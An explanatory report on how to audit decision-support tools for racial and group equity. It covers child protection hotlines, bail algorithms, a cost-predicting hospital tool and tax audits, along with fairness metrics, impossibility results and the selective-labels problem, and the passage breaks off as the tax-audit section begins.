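# Equity audits of algorithmic decision support: can a tool reduce harm to disadvantaged groups, and how can this be measured?

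## What an equity audit of a decision tool asks

An equity audit of a decision support tool measures how staff's use of the tool changes the benefits and harms for different groups of people. A decision support tool is software that gives a person a score, a ranking or a recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Public agencies use such tools when staff must choose whom to investigate, detain, treat or place. The basic question is whether giving staff the tool reduces harm to disadvantaged groups, compared with having the same staff decide without it.

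### The hotline and its two kinds of harm

Child protection shows why that question is hard. In the United States, teachers, police officers, doctors and others phone a hotline when they suspect child abuse or neglect. Staff then either send an investigator, which agencies call a screen-in, or close the report without an investigation, a screen-out. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe the routine in one large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning, hear each caller's account, look up the family's history with the agency and decide within minutes whether to investigate. They investigate about 30 percent of reports. When they screen out a report, the family often never learns that anyone called.

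Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018) point out in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that hotline staff find it difficult to use the histories of everyone named in a report systematically, even where the records exist. The Colorado county's tool condenses such histories into a score from 1 to 20. Its developers trained it on roughly half a million past records to predict whether the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. Removal is the tool's predicted outcome, meaning the recorded event it forecasts, which may differ from the harm people care about.

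Staff can miss a child in danger, or they can investigate a family that did not need it. They evidently miss children often. Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most children whom the agency confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog commentary on the federal government's annual figures, gives a sense of the scale of investigations. Agencies received about 4.4 million reports in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them. Of the children who then had an investigation or a lighter "alternative response", agencies judged 15.8 percent to be victims and recorded 56.2 percent as unsubstantiated.

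That 56.2 percent is not the rate of needless investigations. Child Welfare Monitor stresses that investigators often cannot establish what happened, because the youngest children cannot describe it and adults do not always tell the truth, and that a hotline report predicts later reports of maltreatment almost as well as a substantiated one does. Still, many of these families' homes were presumably not dangerous.

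For these families, the investigation itself is the harm. Human Rights Watch describes unannounced visits to homes and schools, body checks, and parents who called the experience "invasive" and "humiliating". Grimon (2026), in *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents*, found that interventions in borderline cases, where one investigator would step in and another would not, can lead to years of involvement with social services. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18*, 37 percent of US children and 53 percent of Black children become the subject of an investigation before adulthood. An equity audit therefore counts surveillance, meaning contact with an investigating agency, as a burden in its own right.

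Visiting fewer families would ease the burden on them, but investigations also protect children. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above and just below a threshold at which an investigation became the default. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventative care over the next two months, and this held across racial groups. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. So if staff choose families no better than before, changing the number of visits only trades missed danger against needless intrusion. To reduce both, staff have to choose better, which is the case for giving them a tool.

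### Which gaps matter

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often something happens to them, whether or not it is justified. The gap between the 37 and 53 percent above is a disparity. An unwarranted disparity is a difference in treatment between people of different groups who have the same true risk or need. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction. Higher need in one group could justify investigating that group at a higher rate, but it could not justify visiting families whose children face no danger.

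Distinguishing bias from real differences in risk requires information about risk from outside the agency. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting* compared the gap between Black and white children in hotline reports with the gaps in child poverty, infant mortality and similar measures, using national data from 2005 to 2019, and found that the reporting gap was smaller. This is evidence against attributing the whole disparity to bias by the people who call. It does not show whether families with equal risk are treated equally, because the same group average could result from investigating too many safe Black families and too few dangerous ones.

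### Three ways of deciding

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three systems that an evaluator might compare. In human-only decisions, staff work without the tool. In tool-assisted decisions, they see its output and then decide. In tool-only decisions, the agency applies the tool's ranking automatically. An equity audit mainly compares tool-assisted with human-only decisions, because agencies normally choose between those two. The tool-only system is often hypothetical. Grimon and Mills report that it was not a legal or practical option in the Colorado county.

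A biased risk score is a reason for worry, but the effect of showing it to staff depends on the bias they already have. Much criticism of risk scores considers only the scores. Suppose two families, one Black and one white, each have a 10 percent chance that the child is in danger. Staff correctly judge the white family at 10 percent but put the Black family at 30. The tool gives 10 and 15, so it is biased against the Black family. But staff who average their own estimate with the score will put the Black family at 22.5 percent instead of 30, which shrinks the unwarranted gap between the families from 20 percentage points to 12.5.

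A tool trained on data from biased decisions does not always inherit the bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, model police who search Black pedestrians on weaker grounds than white ones, and an algorithm trained on those searches to predict who carries contraband. Searches on weak grounds often find nothing, so the records make Black pedestrians look less risky than they would if the police had been even-handed, and the algorithm recommends fewer searches of them. The algorithm does inherit the bias if it predicts the officers' decision to search, or if the data scientist counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. Foster care removal has features of both cases, because it depends partly on what an investigator finds in the home but is also a decision by officials.

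A tool can make matters worse in several ways. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audit of the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, objects that the tool predicts the agency's own future actions, which the tool itself influences. A high score can lead to an investigation and then a child's removal, which the records count as a correct prediction. The presentation of scores also matters, because the county labels a whole household by a rule that relies on the highest score among its members. The ACLU found that this rule labelled 33 percent of Black households high risk, against 20 percent of others.

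Staff can add their own bias when they respond to a tool's scores. If they follow high scores for Black families and override them for white families, their decisions can be more unequal than either their earlier judgement or the scores. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings that found this pattern.

Removing race from a tool's inputs, a common precaution, does not guarantee fair decisions either. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked people to estimate test-takers' maths scores with the help of an average for similar people. Women had done better than men. Participants who saw an average for both sexes rated women lower than men overall, but the difference disappeared when the average was for the test-taker's own sex. The combined average gave participants no information that could correct a false belief about how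 women and men had scored.

How a score affects staff decisions is therefore an empirical question. In child protection, randomised trials by Grimon and Mills and by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found no evidence that access to a score widened racial gaps.

### The measures, and an invented example

Auditors rely on a handful of quantities, which they compute separately for each group:

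- The selection rate is the share of the group's reports that staff investigate.
- The false positive rate is the share of children *not* in danger whose families staff investigate anyway.
- The false negative rate is the share of children in danger whom staff miss.
- Calibration is a property of a score. A score is calibrated if the event happens as often as the score implies, and calibrated across groups if this holds within each of them.

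The Colorado tool illustrates the last of these. According to Grimon and Mills, the chance of removal is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at a score of 20. If the tool is calibrated across groups, about 48 percent of Black children and about 48 percent of white children with a score of 20 will later go into foster care. This calibration is to removal, so if the agency removes Black children too readily, a tool can match its behaviour perfectly and therefore overstate the danger those children are in.

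Each quantity suggests a standard of fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups), equality of opportunity (equal selection rates among those who qualify), and equality of odds (equal selection rates among those who qualify and equal false positive rates). An imperfect tool generally cannot meet all such standards at once when groups differ in underlying risk.

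An invented case shows how the measures work. An agency receives 1,000 reports about group A and 1,000 about group B, each concerning one child. There are 200 children in danger in group A and 100 in group B. The table gives the results when staff decide alone, when they have a tool, and when the agency investigates more of group B without a tool.

| Policy | Group | Investigated | Found in danger | Missed | Investigated without need | False positive rate | False negative rate |
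|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | A | 500 | 120 | 80 | 380 | 47.5% | 40% |
| Staff alone | B | 300 | 60 | 40 | 240 | 26.7% | 40% |
| Staff with tool | A | 400 | 150 | 50 | 250 | 31.3% | 25% |
| Staff with tool | B | 300 | 70 | 30 | 230 | 25.6% | 30% |
| More of group B | A | 500 | 120 | 80 | 380 | 47.5% | 40% |
| More of group B | B | 400 | 62 | 38 | 338 | 37.6% | 38% |

Without the tool, staff investigate 50 percent of families in group A and 30 percent in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Half of that gap is warranted, in the sense that staff with perfect knowledge would investigate 20 percent of A and 10 percent of B. The rest comes from error, most of which affects group A. A safe family in A has a 47.5 percent chance of being investigated, compared with 26.7 percent for a safe family in B.

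With the tool, the gap in selection rates falls to 10 percentage points. Across both groups, the number of endangered children missed falls from 120 to 80, and the number of needless investigations falls from 620 to 480. Both harms decline in both groups, so there is no need to weigh one against the other. Real results are rarely this clear. If the tool had found more endangered children only by sending investigators to more safe homes, someone would have had to decide how many needless investigations were justified to find one more child. The tool does make false negative rates less equal. Staff alone missed 40 percent of endangered children in each group, while staff with the tool miss 25 percent in A and 30 percent in B. An auditor who required equal false negative rates would count this against the tool, even though staff using it miss ten fewer children in group B.

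The third policy also produces a gap of 10 points, but the improvement is worthless. Nothing changes for group A, while in group B the agency investigates another 100 families and finds two more children in danger. Picking 100 families at random from the 700 that staff had screened out would have found between five and six on average. In total, needless investigations rise from 620 to 718, and the number of missed children falls only from 120 to 118. More generally, Daish and colleagues point out that when groups differ in how many of their members qualify, an agency can equalise selection rates by selecting people who do not qualify.

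A more refined measure of the gap would not have exposed the problem. The difference in false positive rates, a direct measure of unwarranted disparity, also drops under the third policy, from about 21 points to about 10, because safe families in group B now fare nearly as badly as safe families in group A. An auditor has to check the level of both kinds of harm in each group. The same caution applies to real figures. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white screen-in rates in Allegheny County narrowed from 11.3 to 9 points after the tool was introduced. Over the same period, staff investigated a larger share of both groups.

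The invented table has a number in every cell, but no agency has data that complete. Investigators learn something about the homes they visit, but nobody checks the homes behind the screened-out reports. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same difficulty at bail hearings, where a judge who demands cash bail never observes what the person would have done if released without it. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when outcomes are visible only for people who received a particular decision. If staff screen out a child who then comes to harm that nobody reports, the agency's files do not show an error.

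## What theory says can and cannot be measured

Even with complete records, no realistic tool would pass every test of fairness at once. The proof grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not reoffended, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that Northpointe's implied unequal error rates.

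### Why the tests conflict

Her argument uses four quantities, which an auditor can compute for any group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who are truly at risk. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who are at risk. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. They always satisfy this identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The false positive rate follows from the other quantities by arithmetic. In a group of N people, pN are at risk, and the tool flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who are not at risk gives the false positive rate.

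Suppose a tool's flags are right 60 percent of the time in each of two groups, and the tool misses 30 percent of the people at risk in each. If the first group has a base rate of 0.5, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 47 percent. If the second has a base rate of 0.2, its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 12 percent. A person who is not at risk is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the tool is equally reliable in both by two common standards. The same arithmetic applies to the Broward data, where the base rates were closer together, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

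An agency could match the false positive rates while keeping PPV at 60 percent, but to bring the first group's rate down to 12 percent, the tool would have to miss 82.5 percent of the people at risk in that group. Chouldechova calculates that to match the rates this way, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. If both groups had a false negative rate of 30 percent and a false positive rate of 12 percent, 86 percent of flags would be correct in the first group and 60 percent in the second.

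Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people at risk have the same average score in both groups, and so do people not at risk. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate, p. If x is the average score of people at risk and y the average score of everyone else, then p = px + (1−p)y, so y = p/(1−p) × (1−x). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. The three conditions can therefore all hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and a score can come close to meeting all three only when one of those is close to true.

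An imperfect score therefore cannot be calibrated and also have balanced errors for groups that differ in risk. The common audit finding that a calibrated tool has unequal false positive rates may show little more than unequal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to human judgement. So unequal error rates are not in themselves a reason to prefer hotline staff who decide alone over a tool.

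The theorem does not fix the size of the gap. If the flags in the worked example were right 90 percent of the time instead of 60, the false positive rates would be 8 and 2 percent rather than 47 and 12. A tool can still reduce both kinds of error in both groups, which is what matters most when the alternative is staff working without it. The theorem also does not settle which standard should take priority when they conflict. That choice is a judgement about harm rather than statistics, and someone mainly worried about needless investigations will look at false positive rates.

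The theorem also assumes that base rates are known, but an auditor has to estimate them from records. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Many people recorded in the Broward data as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, both the measured base rates and the measured error rates are wrong.

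### How records mislead

Selective labels make some error rates much harder to know than others. Suppose staff investigate 300 of 1,000 reports and find 90 children in danger and 210 safe. They don't know how many children in the 700 screened-out reports were in danger. If 2 percent were, staff missed 14 of 104 endangered children, a false negative rate of 13 percent. If 10 percent were, staff missed 70 of 160, or 44 percent. The false positive rate hardly changes, from 23 to 25 percent, because most of the screened-out children are safe either way. So an agency that investigates a minority of reports can estimate its needless visits fairly well but may have almost no idea how many endangered children it misses. Comparing false negative rates between groups then depends mostly on guesses about the unseen cases.

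A different problem arises when a tool predicts the agency's own actions. For example, an agency might assess 1,000 Black and 1,000 white children, with 100 in danger in each group. If it removes 60 of the endangered children in each group, plus 36 safe Black children and 9 safe white children, the recorded removal rate will be 9.6 percent for Black children and 6.9 percent for white children. A tool calibrated to these removals will give Black children higher scores on average. An auditor may then attribute any gap in error rates to unequal base rates, even though the danger was equal and the agency's decisions created the difference in removal rates. A hospital tool that predicts spending rather than illness has a similar fault, as does a tax tool that predicts whether a return contains an error rather than how much tax is missing.

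Auditors can also go wrong by comparing averages when the evidence of bias is at the margin, in the cases staff only just decide to investigate. Staff may find real danger less often when they visit Black families even if they don't visit them on weaker grounds. Suppose staff apply one standard to everybody and investigate whenever the chance of danger is at least 20 percent. In one group, half of the families they visit have a 20 percent chance and half have an 80 percent chance, so staff find danger in 50 percent of visits. In another group, half have a 20 percent chance and half have a 40 percent chance, so staff find danger in 30 percent of visits.

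Comparing averages can also hide a double standard. If staff visit families in the second group whose chance is only 10 percent, along with others at 90 percent, the average is again 50 percent. To detect the double standard, an auditor has to compare the least risky families that staff chose to investigate in each group, who are at 20 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found that New York judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants who posed the same risk. Average outcomes can misleadingly suggest the opposite. Among defendants whom judges released before trial, Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to miss court or be arrested again, which alone looks like leniency towards Black defendants. The paper also points out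 that a judge can pass a test at the margin and still treat Black and white defendants differently when they would behave identically. This can happen if the judge holds everyone to one standard of estimated risk but uses race, or something correlated with it, to make the estimate.

### Estimating unwarranted disparity

Researchers can get around selective labels when cases are assigned to judges almost at random. New York's courts rotate judges through shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge hears a case is close to random. Some judges release many more defendants than others. Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013 to estimate an unwarranted disparity, defined here as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

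Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants of one race and releases 70, of whom 14 commit misconduct by missing court or getting arrested and 56 behave well. To calculate the release rate for well-behaved defendants, a researcher needs to know how many of the original 100 would have behaved well if released, including the 30 in jail. Because defendants are assigned to judges by chance, each judge sees a similar mix, so the researcher can use the same estimate for all of them. The most lenient judges provide the best evidence for it because they release the most defendants. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 20 percent for judges who release 70 percent of defendants, 22 percent for those who release 80 percent, and 24 percent for those who release 90 percent. Extending this trend gives a rate of 26 percent for a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

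So 74 of the 100 defendants would have behaved well, and the first judge released 56 of them, or 76 percent. She released 14 of the 26 who would not have, or 54 percent. The researcher repeats the calculation for the other race, finds the difference between the races in each rate, and averages the two differences, weighting them by how common each kind of defendant is overall.

In New York, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants, after adjusting for the court and time of the hearing. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62 percent, were unwarranted. Adjusting further for criminal history and type of charge would have made the unwarranted disparity look 17 percent smaller. Many studies of discrimination routinely make this further adjustment, but it can hide some of the discrimination. If earlier policing gave Black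 defendants longer records, a judge who relies on those records can treat equally risky people unequally without considering race.

Besides random assignment, these estimates require that the choice of judge affect later misconduct only through release, and that the extrapolation to full release be roughly right. Missing court or getting arrested must also be the correct measure of what judges are supposed to prevent. But the method needs no theory of how judges think, and judges do not have to agree about which defendants are riskiest.

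*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to child protection in Michigan, using more than 200,000 allegations from 2008 to 2019. The state's hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices mostly assign cases to investigators in rotation. The hidden outcome is what would have happened to removed children if they had stayed at home. The counterpart of the imaginary lenient judge is a "supremely negligent" screener, whose calls almost never lead to foster care.

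Screeners sent calls about Black children to investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment. Among investigated children, investigators placed Black children in foster care 1.7 points, or 50 percent, more often. Over the whole process, a call about a Black child was 1.1 points, or 55 percent, more likely to end in foster care. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 percent of that gap and investigators for the rest. A hotline tool that removed the screeners' entire share would therefore leave most of the gap. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan used the same approach in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* and estimated an unwarranted gap of 8.8 to 10.5 points in Allegheny County's screening decisions.

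The extrapolation is less of a worry in Michigan than in New York. Only about 3.5 percent of investigated cases in Michigan led to foster care, so few outcomes are hidden, and Baron and colleagues got qualitatively similar results from bounds that require no extrapolation. Their outcome measure is a weaker point, because they count a child as having potential for maltreatment if a new investigation follows within six months, and an investigation is itself an agency decision. If people report Black families more readily, Black children in that category are on average safer than the white children in it, and the true disparity is presumably larger than the estimate. The results held up under a range of other measures, however. Another possible problem is that an investigator's visit changes what happens in the home even when the child stays there.

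An unwarranted disparity does not show which group is worse off. In Michigan, nearly all of the disparity in foster care placement came from children with potential for later maltreatment. In this group, 8.5 percent of calls about Black children led to foster care, compared with 4.5 percent of calls about white children. Among children without that potential, the gap was small and statistically insignificant. Earlier research in the state found that children at risk did better when the agency placed them in foster care. Baron and colleagues conclude that the system may be failing white children in dangerous homes, and that placing fewer Black children to equalise rates could do harm.

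The racial categories also need checking. Baron, Doyle and colleagues, in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, compared the race investigators recorded with the race families reported. Investigators misclassified 8 to 9 percent of Black and white children, which hid about 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in placements. Small groups are also difficult to assess because a measured gap is an estimate from a sample and may be mostly noise, as Fan and Wang (2026) stress in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*

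The method can also measure a tool on the same scale as the people it advises. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull) extends it to an algorithm's bail recommendations. This measures the tool-only system, so an audit of tool-assisted decisions must either predict how staff will respond to the tool or observe their responses directly. The method also depends on comparing strict and lenient decision-makers, which an agency cannot do if one committee decides every case.

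### What theory predicts when people use tools

In the police search example from the previous section, biased officers' decisions produce a tool that goes easier on the people they target. This effect, which Rambachan and Roth call "bias reversal", depends on information that officers have but the data lack. Suppose that half the pedestrians of each race look nervous and half look calm, and that nobody records which. Nervous people of either race have a 30 percent chance of carrying contraband and calm people a 10 percent chance, so the average is 20 percent for both races. Officers search a white pedestrian if they think the chance is at least 25 percent, and a Black pedestrian if they think it is at least 5 percent. They search only the nervous white pedestrians but all of the Black ones. The table gives the risk that a tool would assign to each race, depending on how its developers train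 it.

| What the tool predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband, trained only on people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Being searched | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, with everyone not searched counted as carrying nothing | 15% | 20% |

The tool favours Black pedestrians when trained in the first way, because the biased searches of them were a fair sample and the searches of white pedestrians were not. It inherits the bias when trained in either of the other ways on the same officers' records. Rambachan and Roth tested this with data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They deleted some of the real searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias, and retrained the tool each time. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, the tool placed fewer of them in the riskier half under the first kind of training and more under the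 other two.

The result compares more biased training data with less biased data, so it does not show that any particular tool is fair. It also assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. Contraband comes close to meeting that condition, provided that officers do not plant or overlook it, but arrest and foster care removal are much further from meeting it.

Rambachan and Roth study the tool by itself, while Gillis and colleagues model the person who reads its output. In their model, a decision-maker believes that the gap between two groups is δ, but the true gap, Δ, is smaller. A tool that ignores group membership reports one average for both groups. That average can correct the decision-maker's view of the overall level but not of the gap, so the gap in decisions stays at δ. If the tool reports a separate average for each group, the gap in decisions becomes wδ + (1−w)Δ, where w is the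 weight on the old belief. This weight shrinks as the tool's training data grow, and it is smaller for decision-makers who were initially less sure of their beliefs.

For instance, suppose Black and white families both have a 10 percent chance of danger, but staff believe the chance is 15 percent for Black families and 5 percent for white families. A race-blind tool reports 10 percent. Staff already thought the overall average was 10 percent, so they learn nothing and keep their 10-point gap. If the tool instead reports 10 percent for each race separately, staff who move halfway towards those figures will estimate 12.5 percent for Black families and 7.5 percent for white families, a gap of 5 points.

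A race-blind tool thus looks fairest if the agency applies its output automatically, but it can lead to less fair decisions than a race-aware tool once staff are involved. In this model, it does not make decisions less fair than having no tool, because it leaves the staff's gap unchanged. The conclusion also depends on how staff read a score. If they take a score of 10 percent as an estimate for the particular family and average it with their own estimate, even a race-blind score halves the gap. If they take it as an average for similar families of every race, and then add back what they believe about race, the gap stays the same. The model assumes that staff read scores the second way and reason well from mistaken beliefs. It does not cover staff who dislike a group or whose beliefs would not change in response to any data.

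The maths-score experiment by Gillis and colleagues offers limited support. It had 1,241 participants, and the published results are preliminary. Women received lower ratings on average, seemingly because participants misjudged how education and maths ability go together for each sex. The lower ratings did not come from rating women below men of the same age and education. Among men and women with similar profiles, showing participants averages specific to each sex widened the difference in ratings in women's favour, which brought it closer to the true difference. Every participant saw an average of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether having a tool is better than having none.

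Balancing a tool's error rates can backfire for a related reason. According to Gillis and colleagues, Morgan and Pass (2019) showed that, except in trivial cases, a designer cannot remove discrimination from both the tool's classifications and the decisions of the person using them. The identity at the start of this section suggests why. When the tool had equal error rates in both groups, flags were correct 86 percent of the time in one group and 60 percent in the other. Staff who know this have good reason to investigate every flagged family in the first group but only some in the second. Safe families in the first group will then be more likely to get a needless visit, even though the tool flagged safe families at the same rate in both groups.

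## Re-running past decisions with a different tool

Researchers can cheaply explore what a tool might do by applying it to cases that staff have already decided. They train the tool on some of an agency's old records and use it to rank the people in the rest. They then take as many people from the top of the ranking as staff picked and compare the two lists. The exercise puts nobody at risk and can cover hundreds of thousands of cases.

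Re-runs face the selective labels problem. The tool will pick some people whom staff passed over, and the files do not show how those cases would have turned out. A re-run is only as reliable as its method for handling these missing outcomes. The best-known studies of this type, on bail, hospital care and tax audits, used quite different methods.

### Bail in New York

Judges in New York City decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. They base this decision on a prediction of whether the person would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make the same prediction from the defendant's criminal record, current charge and age, but not race. Their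 data covered about 555,000 cases from 2008 to 2013.

Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, part of the re-run can rely on known outcomes alone. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency and started with the people whom the most lenient group had released, all of whose outcomes were on file. The algorithm then hypothetically jailed the people it rated riskiest, one by one, until the release rate fell to that of a stricter group.

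The strictest judges jailed 22.3 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient judges, and their rate of missed court dates was 31 percent lower. If the algorithm had chosen which additional defendants to jail, the same increase in jailing would have cut the rate by 50 percent. It could also have achieved the strict judges' 31 percent reduction with about half the increase in jailing.

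That comparison only ever adds people to jail. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, researchers must also "release" people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records instead. On this basis, the algorithm would cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by 41.9 percent with no rise in missed court dates. (The paper calls its outcome "crime", but these figures count failures to appear. Violent crime also fell in the simulations.)

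This method is weakened by the fact that judges see things in the courtroom that the files leave out. If they tend to jail people who seem unreliable in person, then jailed defendants are riskier than released ones with the same record, and the estimates are too optimistic. The gains remained large when the researchers allowed for this. The comparison of lenient and strict judges, which does not assume that jailed and released defendants with the same record are equally risky, supports the same conclusion. Some of the judges' mistakes are also hard to explain by anything they might have seen. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those they released missed court.

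Kleinberg and colleagues kept the algorithm's ranking within each race but varied how many people of each race were jailed, and the effect on racial gaps depended on that choice. The total number of people jailed is the same under every rule in the table.

| Who decides | Black or Hispanic share of people jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 88.9% | – |
| Algorithm with no adjustment for race | 90.1% | 24.7% |
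| Algorithm, keeping each race's share of the jail population as it was | 88.9% | 24.6% |
| Algorithm, with equal release rates for all races | 82.0% | 23.0% |

Without any adjustment, the algorithm would have made the racial gap slightly wider. Holding the gap at the judges' level barely reduced the algorithm's gain, and removing it reduced the gain by about 7 percent. An agency would need a different cutoff for each race to do this, which US courts might not allow. The gap measures raw racial differences in who goes to jail and doesn't estimate how much of the disparity is unwarranted.

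Jailing fewer people probably matters more to disadvantaged groups than any of these adjustments. Almost nine in ten of the people judges jailed were Black or Hispanic. If jailing fell by 41.9 percent, at least seven in ten of those spared jail would be Black or Hispanic, even if the algorithm released everyone else first.

Later work supports the view that some judges predict badly, but makes a weaker claim about how many. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes about risk, given what they know about defendants. Since this is a minimum, the other judges may or may not predict well.

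### A hospital tool that predicted cost

The bail algorithm predicted the event judges were trying to prevent, but many tools predict something else that is easier to find in a database. Obermeyer and three co-authors examined one of these in 2019. US hospitals and insurers use commercial tools of this kind to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Selection is a benefit here, so the harm to look for is a sick patient being passed over.

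In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

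Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in bail, because a hospital records diagnoses and test results whether or not a patient joins the programme. The researchers could therefore compare the score with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

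The tool did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs over the following year, and Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who checked only calibration to cost would have passed it. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Although every patient in the data had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty still kept some from care, through problems with transport, work or childcare, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes may also have contributed. Because of this spending gap, an accurate forecast of costs makes Black patients look healthier than equally sick white patients.

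The study gives two estimates of how much this mattered, and people often mix them up. In one, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The swap used patients' recorded health, which a tool would have to predict in advance, so 46.5 percent measures the existing gap, not what a replacement tool would achieve.

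The other estimate is closer to what a hospital could do. The researchers trained three new tools on the same data, again without race, and changed only the predicted outcome. They looked at the patients each tool placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Predicted outcome | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
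| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The selected patients were also sicker, but had lower costs. If the programme exists to manage illness, the change is worthwhile. If it exists to save money, the choice is less obvious, although Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital.

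The measure of health also comes from medical records, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If poor access to care lowers spending on Black patients, it presumably leaves some of their illnesses undiagnosed too, so the true gap could be larger than the study found.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to test an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. At equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This test also re-ran old data. When the study came out, the manufacturer was still planning its new version, so there were no results from patients whom a hospital had enrolled using the new score.

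### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

Being selected for a tax audit is a burden. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually holds back a low-income taxpayer's refund while it audits the return, and people who don't answer its letters generally lose the credit they claimed. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014.

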